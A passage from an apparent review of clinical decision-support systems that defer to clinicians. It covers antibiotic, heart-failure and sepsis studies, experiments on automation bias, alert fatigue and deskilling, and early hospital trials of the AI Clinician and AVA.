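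For example, suppose the doctor is likely to prescribe ciprofloxacin, with a 94 percent chance of success. The expected reward is 0.92 × 0.94, or about 0.865. With no bonus, the program would prescribe nitrofurantoin if its chance of success were above 85 percent, but with λ = 0.05 the chance would have to be above 91 percent. Nitrofurantoin worked against 89 percent of the test infections, so for an average patient this bonus would make the program defer instead of prescribing nitrofurantoin.

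During training, the program receives the reward for the treatment the doctor prescribed, so it learns the kinds of patients for whom doctors tend to choose well without needing a model of how they choose. Unlike the formula for V_defer, this method also counts the benefit of choices that doctors based on information missing from the records.

Boominathan and colleagues varied the bonus and compared the program's choices with the doctors' in cases where the program did not defer. The table also shows the size of those differences across the test samples.

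| Deferral rate | Cases the program decides | Drop in ineffective prescriptions among them | Ineffective prescriptions avoided | Drop in second-line use among them | Second-line prescriptions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 2,170 | 2.0 points | 43 | 20 points | 430 |
| 85% | about 590 | 3.1 points | 18 | 29 points | 170 |

As the deferral rate rises, each recommendation becomes more valuable, but the total benefit falls by more than half. Boominathan and colleagues argue that doctors may pay more attention to a program that makes fewer recommendations. By these figures, the higher deferral rate would prevent more ineffective prescriptions only if doctors followed nearly all of the recommendations at that rate and ignored more than half of them at the lower one.

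The laboratory tested all four drugs on each sample, so the researchers could score the program and the doctor on the same infection. This makes the comparison unusually clean, because they needed no weights and sicker patients getting different drugs could not bias the result. The researchers call this a special case that is "much simpler" than the usual one. They mention one other possible source of such data, in which laboratories implant a patient's tumour in mice and try several cancer drugs on it, but no comparable test exists for giving fluids to a septic patient.

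Even so, a hospital might get most of the policy's improvement over doctors from a one-line guideline to give every patient nitrofurantoin. Without deferral, one version of the policy prescribed an ineffective drug in 10.7 percent of cases and a second-line drug in 0.9 percent, compared with 11.9 and 33.6 percent for doctors. Giving everyone nitrofurantoin would have been ineffective in 11.0 percent of cases, with no second-line drugs. Doctors did worse largely because they prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to about a third of patients, although nearly 20 percent of infections were resistant to it. Personal recommendations helped more in versions of the policy that used second-line drugs about as often as doctors did. One of these prescribed an ineffective drug in 8.9 percent of cases, compared with about 9.6 percent for assigning nitrofurantoin and ciprofloxacin at random with the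 same share of second-line drugs.

Doctors also prescribed differently in the two periods. They gave second-line drugs to 42.5 percent of patients in the training data but 33.5 percent in the test data, and their use of nitrofurantoin more than doubled. A program trained on the older prescriptions would tend to underestimate how well doctors prescribed in the later period and defer to them too rarely. The program still outperformed the doctors in the test, but a hospital would have to keep retraining the deferral action as practice changed.

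Laboratory resistance also doesn't show whether a patient recovered. The reward includes only effectiveness and second-line use, so a doctor who avoids nitrofurantoin because of an allergy can appear to have made a mistake. Because the study involves only one decision, it can't test whether it is better to defer now or later.

### Heart failure, where the program defers when it is uncertain

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) applies deferral to a harder decision, how to treat patients hospitalized for heart failure who develop a sudden kidney injury. Diuretics remove the fluid that builds up when the heart is weak, but they may also harm the kidneys. There is no clear guideline, so doctors treat similar patients differently, which lets researchers compare the treatments.

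The decision comes when a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, first rises by more than 0.3 milligrams per decilitre above its level at admission. The program recommends either lowering the diuretic dose or keeping it the same or raising it. The outcome is how far creatinine returns to its original level within a week:

recovery = (level at decision − later level) / (level at decision − level at admission)

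If creatinine rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and then falls to 1.2, recovery is 60 percent. Gutman and colleagues had records of 2,157 such stays at a large university hospital from 2004 to 2015 and set aside 530 for testing.

Their program defers for either of two reasons. Let e(x) be the estimated probability that doctors would keep or raise the dose for a patient with features x, and let [L(x), U(x)] be the range of plausible values for the difference in outcome between the two options. The program defers if

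e(x) < 0.21, or e(x) > 0.90, or L(x) ≤ 0 ≤ U(x)

The limits on e(x) exclude patients for whom doctors almost always make the same choice, which ensures overlap, meaning enough records of both options. Gutman and colleagues add that doctors are unlikely to want advice about such patients. The condition on the range means the program can't determine which option is better.

The program deferred for 49 or 69 of the 530 test patients because they had too little overlap. The count is unclear because the paper gives the number with enough overlap as 481 in one place and 461 in another. The program deferred for a further 139 patients because the effect was uncertain, bringing the total to between 35 and 39 percent of patients.

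Gutman and colleagues assumed that unrecorded information could distort the odds of treatment by a factor of only about 1.1, compared with 8 in the earlier example of a sign that doctors see but don't write down. They also made no allowance for sampling error when deciding which patients to defer. Even with this small allowance for uncertainty, the better option was unclear for nearly 30 percent of the patients with enough overlap, which suggests that many of the estimated effects were close to zero. With a more cautious setting, the policy would defer many more patients.

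Average kidney recovery under the doctors' actual treatment was 22.1 percent. The table compares it with doubly robust estimates for several policies.

| Policy | Estimated kidney recovery |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 22.1% |
| Random choice, in the same proportions as doctors | 22.8% |
| Ridge regression | 45.8% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 40.9% |
| BART (another tree method) | 20.2% |
| Lower the dose for everyone | 37.6% |
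| Keep or raise the dose for everyone | 13.4% |

These figures are for the version that defers only for lack of overlap. Gutman and colleagues also plot results for the more cautious version, but the tables leave it out and so don't show how much the benefit changed among patients who still got a recommendation. Removing patients with effects near zero should raise the average benefit among the rest, as in the antibiotic study, without adding to the total benefit.

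The two best methods appear to double kidney recovery, and both had higher estimated recovery than the doctors in more than 98 percent of resamples of the test data. But their estimates of which patients benefit from which dose were only weakly correlated, at 0.22 on the training data. Gutman and colleagues say that low correlation between such models is a warning sign. The BART policy, which used the same records, had lower estimated recovery than the doctors.

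Lowering everyone's dose did nearly as well as the learned policies, and the differences weren't statistically significant. It had a drawback that the main outcome doesn't measure, because under this rule the estimated share of patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within 30 days was higher than under current care. The ridge policy, the best for the kidneys, had a similar readmission rate to the fixed rule. The XGBoost policy had a lower rate than current care, so it may strike a better balance. (Some patients may have died within the 30 days, which complicates this comparison.)

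The program measures its uncertainty about kidney recovery alone. When it estimates with little uncertainty that a lower dose is better for the kidneys, it can recommend that dose instead of deferring, even if the patient's heart needs the higher one. To avoid this, the program would have to estimate the effects on both the kidneys and the heart and defer when they favor different doses, or the hospital would have to decide how much kidney recovery is worth one readmission.

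A policy's uncertainty also doesn't show that the doctor knows better. By this measure, doctors' choices did no better than random doses in the same proportions, so the results don't indicate that doctors picked the right patients for each dose. They may have been trying to protect the heart, which wouldn't improve their results on this outcome. Gutman and colleagues accept that deferring on uncertainty may not give the best combined result, and suggest modelling the deferral decision directly in future work.

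### A filter that changes the dose

A hospital may not have a clinician free whenever a policy makes an error. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) use a software filter to catch some of these errors instead. They first train a sepsis policy with penalties for breaking four constraints based on the 2021 Surviving Sepsis guidelines. The filter then checks every dose before the system gives it and replaces doses that break the constraints. It changed about 21 percent of decisions and cut the violation rate from 22.88 to 0.41 percent.

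Zhang and Mi tested the system in a simulator that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built from the records of about 17,000 patients (*ICU-Sepsis*, 2024). Before filtering, 78.4 percent of simulated patients survived under the policy. Choudhary and colleagues report that 78 percent survive when doses are chosen at random and 88 percent survive under the best possible policy. The trained policy broke fewer rules than the alternatives Zhang and Mi tried, but kept simulated patients alive about as often as random dosing.

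The simulator also can't show how many lives a filter might save. If clinicians gave a dose 20 times or fewer in some state, the simulator has too little data to model that dose, so it uses the average effect of the more common doses in that state. A rare and dangerous dose therefore looks no worse than ordinary treatment. Researchers can count how often the filter blocks such a dose, but they can't tell what the dose would have done to a patient. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to guide medical practice at all.

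A filter can enforce any rule that depends only on the recorded state and the proposed dose. For example, the 2026 guidelines recommend giving fluids before vasopressors, according to NEJM Clinician. A program can instantly check proposed doses against that rule for all patients at once, at any hour, so it avoids the queues and unanswered calls that come with deferral.

A dose can satisfy every rule in a filter and still be wrong for the patient. The filter can't detect a false blood-pressure reading caused by a slipped sensor, an unrecorded agreement between the family and doctors to stop aggressive treatment, or a patient's condition that makes the usual rule harmful. A clinician can detect all three, but the system doesn't call one when a dose passes the filter.

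Written rules also go out of date. Guideline Central (2026) notes that the 2026 guideline replaces many of the 2021 recommendations, so a hospital with a filter based on the 2021 edition would have to review the filter's constraints. Until then, the filter might block doses that the new guideline recommends.

The two safeguards can work together. On the example ward, a filter that changed 21 percent of the 120 daily decisions would make about 25 changes, close to the 24 calls that the clinicians have time for. The system could give the corrected dose at once and ask a clinician to review it, so the patient would have a reasonable treatment even if nobody answered.

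### Why the gains can't be ranked

| Study | What happens at a deferral | Share deferred | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Clinician decides without an alert | 59% of daily decisions | Estimated deaths fall from 6.2% to 5.7% |
| Boominathan and colleagues | Doctor's own prescription stands | 45% to 85%, depending on the bonus | Ineffective prescriptions fall by 2.0 to 3.1 points where the program decides |
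| Gutman and colleagues | Doctor decides without a recommendation | 35% to 39% of patients | Estimated kidney recovery rises from 22% to as much as 46%, with deferral for overlap only |
| Zhang and Mi | No deferral, but a program changes 21% of doses | None | Rule violations fall from 22.9% to 0.4% |

The deferral rates are not comparable, because a high rate means something different in each study. For Lee and colleagues, it means that diuretics seem to make little difference to most patients. In the antibiotic study it mainly reflects the bonus the researchers chose, and for Gutman and colleagues it depends on how much uncertainty they allow. (In Joshi and colleagues' HIV case studies, every deferral meant a different drug regimen.)

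The results also cover different groups of patients. The 3.1-point improvement in the antibiotic study applies only to the 15 percent of patients for whom the program decided. Averaged over all patients, it is 0.47 points, close to the 0.52 points in the diuretic study. But the diuretic study measured deaths, and the antibiotic study measured prescriptions of drugs that the infection resists, which a doctor can often correct when the laboratory result arrives a few days later.

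The evidence behind the figures differs just as much. The antibiotic figures come from direct comparisons on the same infections. The diuretic and heart failure figures would be wrong if doctors had acted on information missing from the records. The filter's figures come from a simulator. A small gain in the antibiotic study is therefore more credible than a large one in the heart failure study. To rank the deferral rules, researchers would have to apply them all to the same policy and patients and report the total benefit at each deferral rate.

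All three hospital studies assign each deferred patient the outcome in the record, which assumes that the system has no effect on doctors when it defers. This assumption is plausible at first, because a deferral shows doctors nothing new. But once doctors learn that Lee and colleagues' alerts appear only when a diuretic should make a difference, they may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the choice doesn't matter, and give it less thought.

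## Experiments on how clinicians respond

The sequential rule and the hospital studies both assume that doctors will make deferred decisions the same way they made decisions before the program was introduced. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians similar cases with and without a message that a model has deferred. The experiments so far use written cases, photographs or a mannequin, and none has a clinician take over a patient whom a program has been treating.

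### Clinicians who know that a model has deferred

For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who care for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The common causes, with their standard treatments, are pneumonia (antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (steroids). A patient can have any combination of these, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions for every patient.

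Each clinician read nine cases, the first three without any help. For the other six, a model estimated how likely each cause was. Of the clinicians, 125 saw all of the estimates. For the other 134, the researchers hid every wrong estimate and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral was not a prediction about whether the patient had the condition.

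The table covers the decisions on which the model was wrong or would defer.

| | No model | Model's estimate shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without a model. The 11-point rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the 7-point drop in overall accuracy was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions whose estimates they could see.

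The cases without a model always came first, and no group continued without one, so tiredness could have affected the results. A general tendency to treat less towards the end of the survey would explain the missed treatments, but it should also have reduced the unneeded treatments, which did not fall.

A change of this size can make deferring the worse choice. Suppose a learned policy would treat 65 percent of the patients who need a drug, and would give the drug unnecessarily as often as clinicians do. Clinicians working without a model treat 69 percent of the patients who need it, so the rule defers to them. If they treat only 58 percent after a deferral, deferring lowers the share of these patients treated by 7 points instead of raising it by 4.

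Telling people that a model has deferred can also improve their accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The model would have deferred on all 80 photographs, but participants were told this for only half of the photographs. They were right 58.4 percent of the time with no information about the model and 61.9 percent when they knew only that it had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which delegation by an AI system improved people's performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about the delegation.

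The results may differ because each photograph involved a single question, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' model could give an estimate for pneumonia and defer on heart failure in the same patient. A clinician who sees an estimate for one condition can easily take a missing estimate for another to mean that the patient doesn't have it. Under Joshi and colleagues' rule, the clinician makes the whole treatment decision when the system defers, which is more like the photograph task. A sepsis system that set the fluid dose and deferred only on the vasopressor would be more like the respiratory cases.

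### Whether to show the program's own suggestion

Bondi and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the model's answer. Seeing it lowered their average accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 percent. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. The images the model got wrong were also hard for people, and people followed the model more often when they were unsure.

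By these figures, showing people the model's answer would help only if the model were right on more than about 63 percent of the cases it defers. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them. It was right on 57.7 percent of all the images it deferred, and at that rate the average harm from showing its answer would have been less than one point.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that showing people the AI's estimate had almost no effect on accuracy when members of the public checked whether statements were true. Their best system decided the statements on which the AI was confident and passed the rest to people. The system was right on 74.9 percent of statements when people could see the AI's estimate for the statements they received and 74.7 percent when they couldn't, a difference that could easily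 be due to chance.

The results give the deferral rule some support. People working without the AI's estimates got 64 percent of the uncertain statements right. These are the statements a system would defer, and at least in this simple task, that accuracy predicted fairly well how others did when told that the AI was uncertain. Where the AI was confident, accuracy without its estimates was a poor predictor, because the estimates helped people a lot.

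For treatment, it seems best to hide the learned policy's dose until the clinician has chosen one. The system defers when it expects the policy's dose to be worse than the clinician's, so letting the policy's dose sway the clinician removes part of the benefit of deferring.

### Overriding unsafe doses on a simulated ward

The most realistic experiment on sepsis dosing tests a different arrangement, in which a doctor sees a recommendation for every patient and can reject it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The team included Komorowski, who led the development of the AI Clinician, but it wrote the recommended doses itself instead of taking them from that system.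 It told the doctors that the doses came from a system that had done well on past records but had not yet been tested on new patients.

Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis from different causes, such as pneumonia, an infected heart valve or a perforated bowel. The doctor examined the patient, prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour and said whether they wanted a second opinion. The doctor then saw the recommendation and could revise the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

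Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were unsafe, with extreme doses of one or both treatments. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reports that other doctors in a pilot agreed with 93 percent of the safe and unsafe labels.

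The doctors stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the 152 safe ones. Festor and colleagues report in the abstract that 92 percent of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations, but they include doctors who didn't stop the dose and only asked for senior help. They assume a senior doctor would probably have stopped it. No senior doctor took part, and one might not be free on a night shift.

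Doctors changed their own prescription in 46 percent of the trials after seeing the recommendation. Unsafe recommendations moved the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and safe ones by 0.01. In some scenarios, such as the second, the unsafe recommendation significantly shifted vasopressor doses across the whole group, but had no apparent effect on doctors who did not ask for a second opinion. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice therefore tended to be those who wanted help. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40 percent before the recommendation to 57 percent after an unsafe one. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones, at 70 percent compared with 28 percent.

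In one of each doctor's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept their decision. The other two, both junior, had initially stopped the unsafe dose but then let it through.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data for half of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37 percent more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong.

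These doctors had better conditions for catching errors than most wards offer, because they had no time pressure, had already written down their own dose, and were looking at errors chosen to be obvious. A third of the recommendations were also unsafe, which is far more than any hospital would accept. If only 5 percent of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors stopped safe and unsafe doses at the same rates as in the experiment, they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe doses and 276 of the 950 safe ones. They might also become less watchful if unsafe doses were that rare.

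No program in this study decided to hand a patient over to a doctor, so the 83 percent figure is weak evidence about a system that acts alone and sometimes defers. In such a system, the doctor never sees an unsafe dose that the deferral rule fails to flag.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a program's advice even when it is wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians did worse when they saw wrong estimates than when they saw none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were likewise less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

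Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which some doctors received advice containing errors and others received error-free advice. The registry DecenTrialz lists 44 participants. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower with the wrong advice, according to the KAUST seminar notice *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026). The notice describes the comparison group as unassisted, but the trial's abstract says that this group received correct advice. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice.

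Doctors may rely on programs less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, in which doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes that were almost indistinguishable from other doctors' notes. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial didn't deliberately give doctors wrong advice.

Deferral can reduce automation bias by hiding bad suggestions, but it can't hide treatment that has already begun. A clinician who takes over a patient on a norepinephrine infusion can see the rate the program chose, and automation bias may lead them to leave it unchanged, though none of these experiments tested this.

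Too much advice causes a different problem, alert fatigue. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites hospital research in which giving clinicians large numbers of recommendations substantially reduced the share they accepted. It also cites a study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI results because reconciling them with their own judgement was too tiring.

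In one experiment, people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it at random. The advice was always sound, and equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves knowledgeable became less likely to accept constant advice over time. Occasionally withholding advice reduced this decline and made them more willing to accept advice overall. It tended to have the opposite effect on people who considered themselves less knowledgeable.

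The participants were not clinicians, but the result supports Lee and colleagues' plan to show few diuretic alerts, at least for experienced doctors. Junior doctors may respond differently, since they already ask for more help. In a system that acts alone, each deferral is an alert, so a needless call does harm beyond the ten minutes it takes if it makes the clinician slower to answer the next one.

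### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a program can mark possible growths on the video. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a drop of 6 points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so a change in the kind of patients could explain some of the drop.

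In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
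| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the program, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their earlier odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the odds after exposure were 0.69 times the earlier odds (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian interval excludes a drop as large as the main Polish estimate, but both intervals include a modest drop. The two studies also counted different things, and three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

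A deferral system could affect skill more than either study suggests, because colonoscopists still perform every procedure themselves. On the example ward, clinicians have time for only 24 of the 120 dosing decisions each day, so they would make a fifth of the decisions they made before. No study has measured how this would affect their skill over several years, or how it would affect trainees who have never made the other four-fifths. Systems that only display advice avoid this problem because the clinician still makes every decision.

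### What happens to the value of deferring

Deferred cases are usually harder than average. Individual volunteers label ordinary photographs from the wildlife cameras correctly about 96 percent of the time, but Bondi and colleagues' participants, working without help, were right on only 58 percent of the deferred ones. The two groups were different people, and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the model got wrong. The sequential rule estimates clinicians' results separately for each patient state, so it allows for any difficulty that the records capture. But those records come from days that also included easy decisions, so we can't learn from them how clinicians cope when every decision is hard.

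Clinicians would also take over patients they had not been following. The respiratory cases were new to the clinicians both with and without the model, so any harm from not knowing the patient would add to the 11-point rise in missed treatments. Any loss of skill would add to it too.

Let π_h(a|s) be the probability that a clinician gives treatment a in state s after a handover. If the values of the treatments themselves stay the same, deferring is worth less than the records suggest by

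Σ_a [π_0(a|s) − π_h(a|s)] Q(s,a,t)

This is positive if clinicians choose worse treatments after a handover than they did in the records. Even then, the system should not necessarily defer less, because clinicians who do worse now will probably also do worse at later handovers, which makes waiting less attractive too.

In the earlier example, a stable patient was worth 10 and the learned policy's dose left 40 percent of patients unstable, so deferring was worth 10.6 and waiting 9.4. If clinicians instead leave 15 percent unstable after a handover, up from 10, and their later help raises an unstable patient's value to only 5, down from 6, then deferring is worth 1 + 8.5 + 0.75 = 10.25 and waiting is worth 1 + 6 + 2 = 9. The advantage of deferring is then 1.25, close to the earlier 1.2.

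The system would therefore call clinicians about as often, so the deferral rate would not reveal the problem. But if stable patients do equally well with or without the program, a ward that never installed it would still achieve 10.6. The proof that the mixture policy is at least as good as clinicians alone no longer applies, because it assumes clinicians treat patients equally well with and without the program.

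### Training, explanations and new estimates

Practice with such systems may make handovers safer. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, deferral raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, but by only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience with the tools may not explain the difference. KAUST reports that a general course on AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in a randomised trial. But the doctors in the automation-bias trial had also had AI training, and wrong advice still misled them. It might be better for clinicians to rehearse the handover itself in a simulation suite like Festor and colleagues', with patients whom the program has already treated for several hours.

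The clinician also needs a handover note. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024) points to the need for structured communication when an AI system passes a patient to a clinician. The note could list the doses given so far, the patient's response and the reason for deferring, and could include Joshi and colleagues' breakdown of the uncertainty.

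The reason for a deferral matters because "clinicians usually do better here" and "there are too few similar patients to tell" call for different responses. Stating the reason might also stop people from taking a deferral to mean that no treatment is needed. But the evidence on explanations is discouraging. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study did not look at explanations more when a dose was dangerous, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites findings that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. A reason for deferring may work better, because those explanations supported a recommendation and a deferral makes none. Researchers could test this by repeating the respiratory experiment with several versions of the message, including one that asks for an explicit yes or no on each deferred treatment.

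The most direct remedy is to measure how clinicians treat patients after handovers and replace π_0 with the result. One could follow the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who first measured how people performed with different AI estimates, used the results to design several ways of dividing the work, and then tested these on new participants. For every design, the predicted accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

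A hospital would have far less data. Measuring a rate of about 40 percent to within 5 percentage points (two standard errors) takes about 380 handovers, or 16 days of calls on the example ward. Measuring it separately for each of 100 patient states would take more than four years, so the hospital would probably have to estimate one correction for all states, or a few for broad groups of patients.

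The records would also show clinicians' decisions only in states where the system defers, so they would no longer reveal whether clinicians had improved or lost skill in the other states. The ward could send a random 5 percent of the remaining 96 daily decisions to clinicians, which would use about five of its 24 daily calls. Those calls would bring the patients concerned little immediate benefit, but without them the estimate of π_0 in the other states would become increasingly out of date.

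## Studies at the bedside and the rules for clinical use

A hospital can measure how clinicians treat patients after a handover only once a deferral system is running on its wards. No published study appears to have tested a learned deferral rule on real patients, and few learned treatment policies of any kind have been tested on them. Most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, according to the review *From Protocols to Phenotypes*.

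VentPilot, a policy for ventilator settings published in October 2026, is typical. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that VentPilot's developers trained it on 3,002 patients and tested it on the records of 1,294 others. Patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator at a hospital in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. But no clinician had treated these patients on VentPilot's advice, and those whose care was closer to it may have been less ill.

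### Six stages of evidence

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) divides the route from patient records to routine use into six stages. The last column of the table shows how each stage applies to a deferral rule.

| Stage | Zhao's question | What a deferral rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Is the decision problem clinically faithful? | A definition of what happens to the patient during a call, and if nobody answers |
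| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Enough records of the doses the policy would give without calling |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | An estimate for the mixture policy, not only for the learned policy |
| Stress testing | Does performance survive plausible change? | Tests with slow answers, missing data and worse decisions after handovers |
| Prospective study | Does it help in the workflow? | A silent trial, then use by clinicians, then a controlled trial |
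| Lifecycle | Does the value last after launch? | Continued checks on deferrals, overrides and outcomes |

Zhao objects that many studies measure uncertainty without specifying what the system should do about it. In Zhao's scheme, the system uses its uncertainty to choose whether to recommend a treatment, defer, collect more information, limit itself to fewer treatments or escalate to a human. Joshi and colleagues' rule already uses uncertainty to decide when to defer, but the other responses could reduce how often the system calls a clinician. A sepsis system that was uncertain about large changes in norepinephrine could make small changes itself and call a clinician only for larger ones. If its uncertainty came from an old lactate reading, it could request a new one before calling.

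The right response also depends on whether an error can be undone. Zhao writes that a program can cautiously try out a low-cost message to a patient, while a drug or device may need prior evidence and close oversight.

### The AI Clinician in hospital

The AI Clinician's developers at Imperial College London registered two hospital studies. The first, XP1, was to run the program in "shadow mode" at two trusts (hospital groups) of Britain's National Health Service, with its recommendations hidden from the treating staff. The researchers could then compare the doses it recommended with those patients received. In a second stage, they would show the recommendations to clinicians to test whether clinicians accepted the tool and whether it worked technically. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* dates the ethics committee's opinion to January 2022 and gives a planned duration of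 about 19 months.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists XP1 as still enrolling, with a target of 15 participants, but the description of the follow-up study, XP2, refers to XP1 as already done. According to that description, off-duty intensive-care doctors in XP1 reviewed batches of patient data with the names removed, which let the team connect the program to live health records and check its safety. XP1 doesn't appear to have published results.

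XP2 would put the program on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive-care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a target of 64 participants, including doctors and patients, and lists the study as not yet enrolling. The record copied by Syfrah (2023) gives a planned completion date of June 2023, but nobody has updated it since February of that year, and its status is now "unknown". This study appears to have no published results either.

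XP2's main outcomes are mostly practical, such as how often the program fails to respond, how long it takes and how much of the data it needs is available at any hour. For each recommendation, the doctor also records whether the dose seems appropriate, too high or too low, whether they will change their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The last answers could show the states in which doctors object to the policy, but not who was right. A deferral rule trained on them would therefore learn to predict disagreement rather than the value gap.

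Both studies also admit only senior doctors, although the junior doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulation asked for help far more often. They exclude patients who are not for full treatment, so they can't test whether the program can detect when its goal of survival doesn't suit a patient.

The developers estimated that the AI Clinician could cut deaths by a tenth. A trial would need about 3,550 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 30 to 27 percent. XP1 and XP2 are far too small for that, and the team designed XP2 only to prepare for a large randomised trial.

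Running the program live can still expose an error that retrospective tests miss. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes work by Shengpu Tang and colleagues, who found that most reinforcement learning papers on sepsis from the past decade, including their own, had misaligned the data in time, an error similar to one Frost and colleagues found in insulin records. In Tang's simulations, systems with this flaw would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states and did not change mortality. Correcting the flaw reduced mortality by 8 to 10 percent. The AI Clinician may have the same flaw, because it takes a patient's state and dose from the same four-hour block. At the bedside, the program has to choose a dose before the measurements from later in the block exist.

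### Whether clinicians can spot the machine

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are testing a different system, an AI ventilator assistant called AVA, without using it on patients. AVA recommends treatment for people on a ventilator with sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, call the study a Clinician Turing Test. They plan to recruit 350 critical-care clinicians from six US hospitals. Each will read nine written cases based on real patients. Each case will include a treatment plan, randomly either AVA's or the one from the clinicians who treated the patient. The main outcome is how accurately participants identify the source of each plan. They will also rate how safe and appropriate it is.

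The study began in December 2025 and was due to finish in May 2026. Syfrah (2025) contains no results, and its copy of the registry record describes four cases from each source instead of nine in total.

AVA would pass if participants did about as well as by guessing. Angeli Gazola and colleagues argue that passing would be a strong early sign that AVA is safe and appropriate. It would at least make it unlikely that AVA often recommends plans no clinician would consider. But a program that only copied clinicians should also pass, and it would offer patients nothing new. A program that improved on usual care would sometimes have to recommend something unusual, which could make it easier to spot.

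Rare errors are also hard to find this way. If 5 percent of AVA's plans were dangerous and every participant read the same nine cases, there would be a 63 percent chance that none of the nine contained a dangerous plan, however many clinicians took part. The safety ratings are more useful than the guesses, because a participant can recognise a plan as human and still think it wrong. Neither measure shows whether AVA's plans lead to better outcomes than clinicians' own, or for which patients AVA should defer to a clinician.

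### A learned rule as a hypothesis

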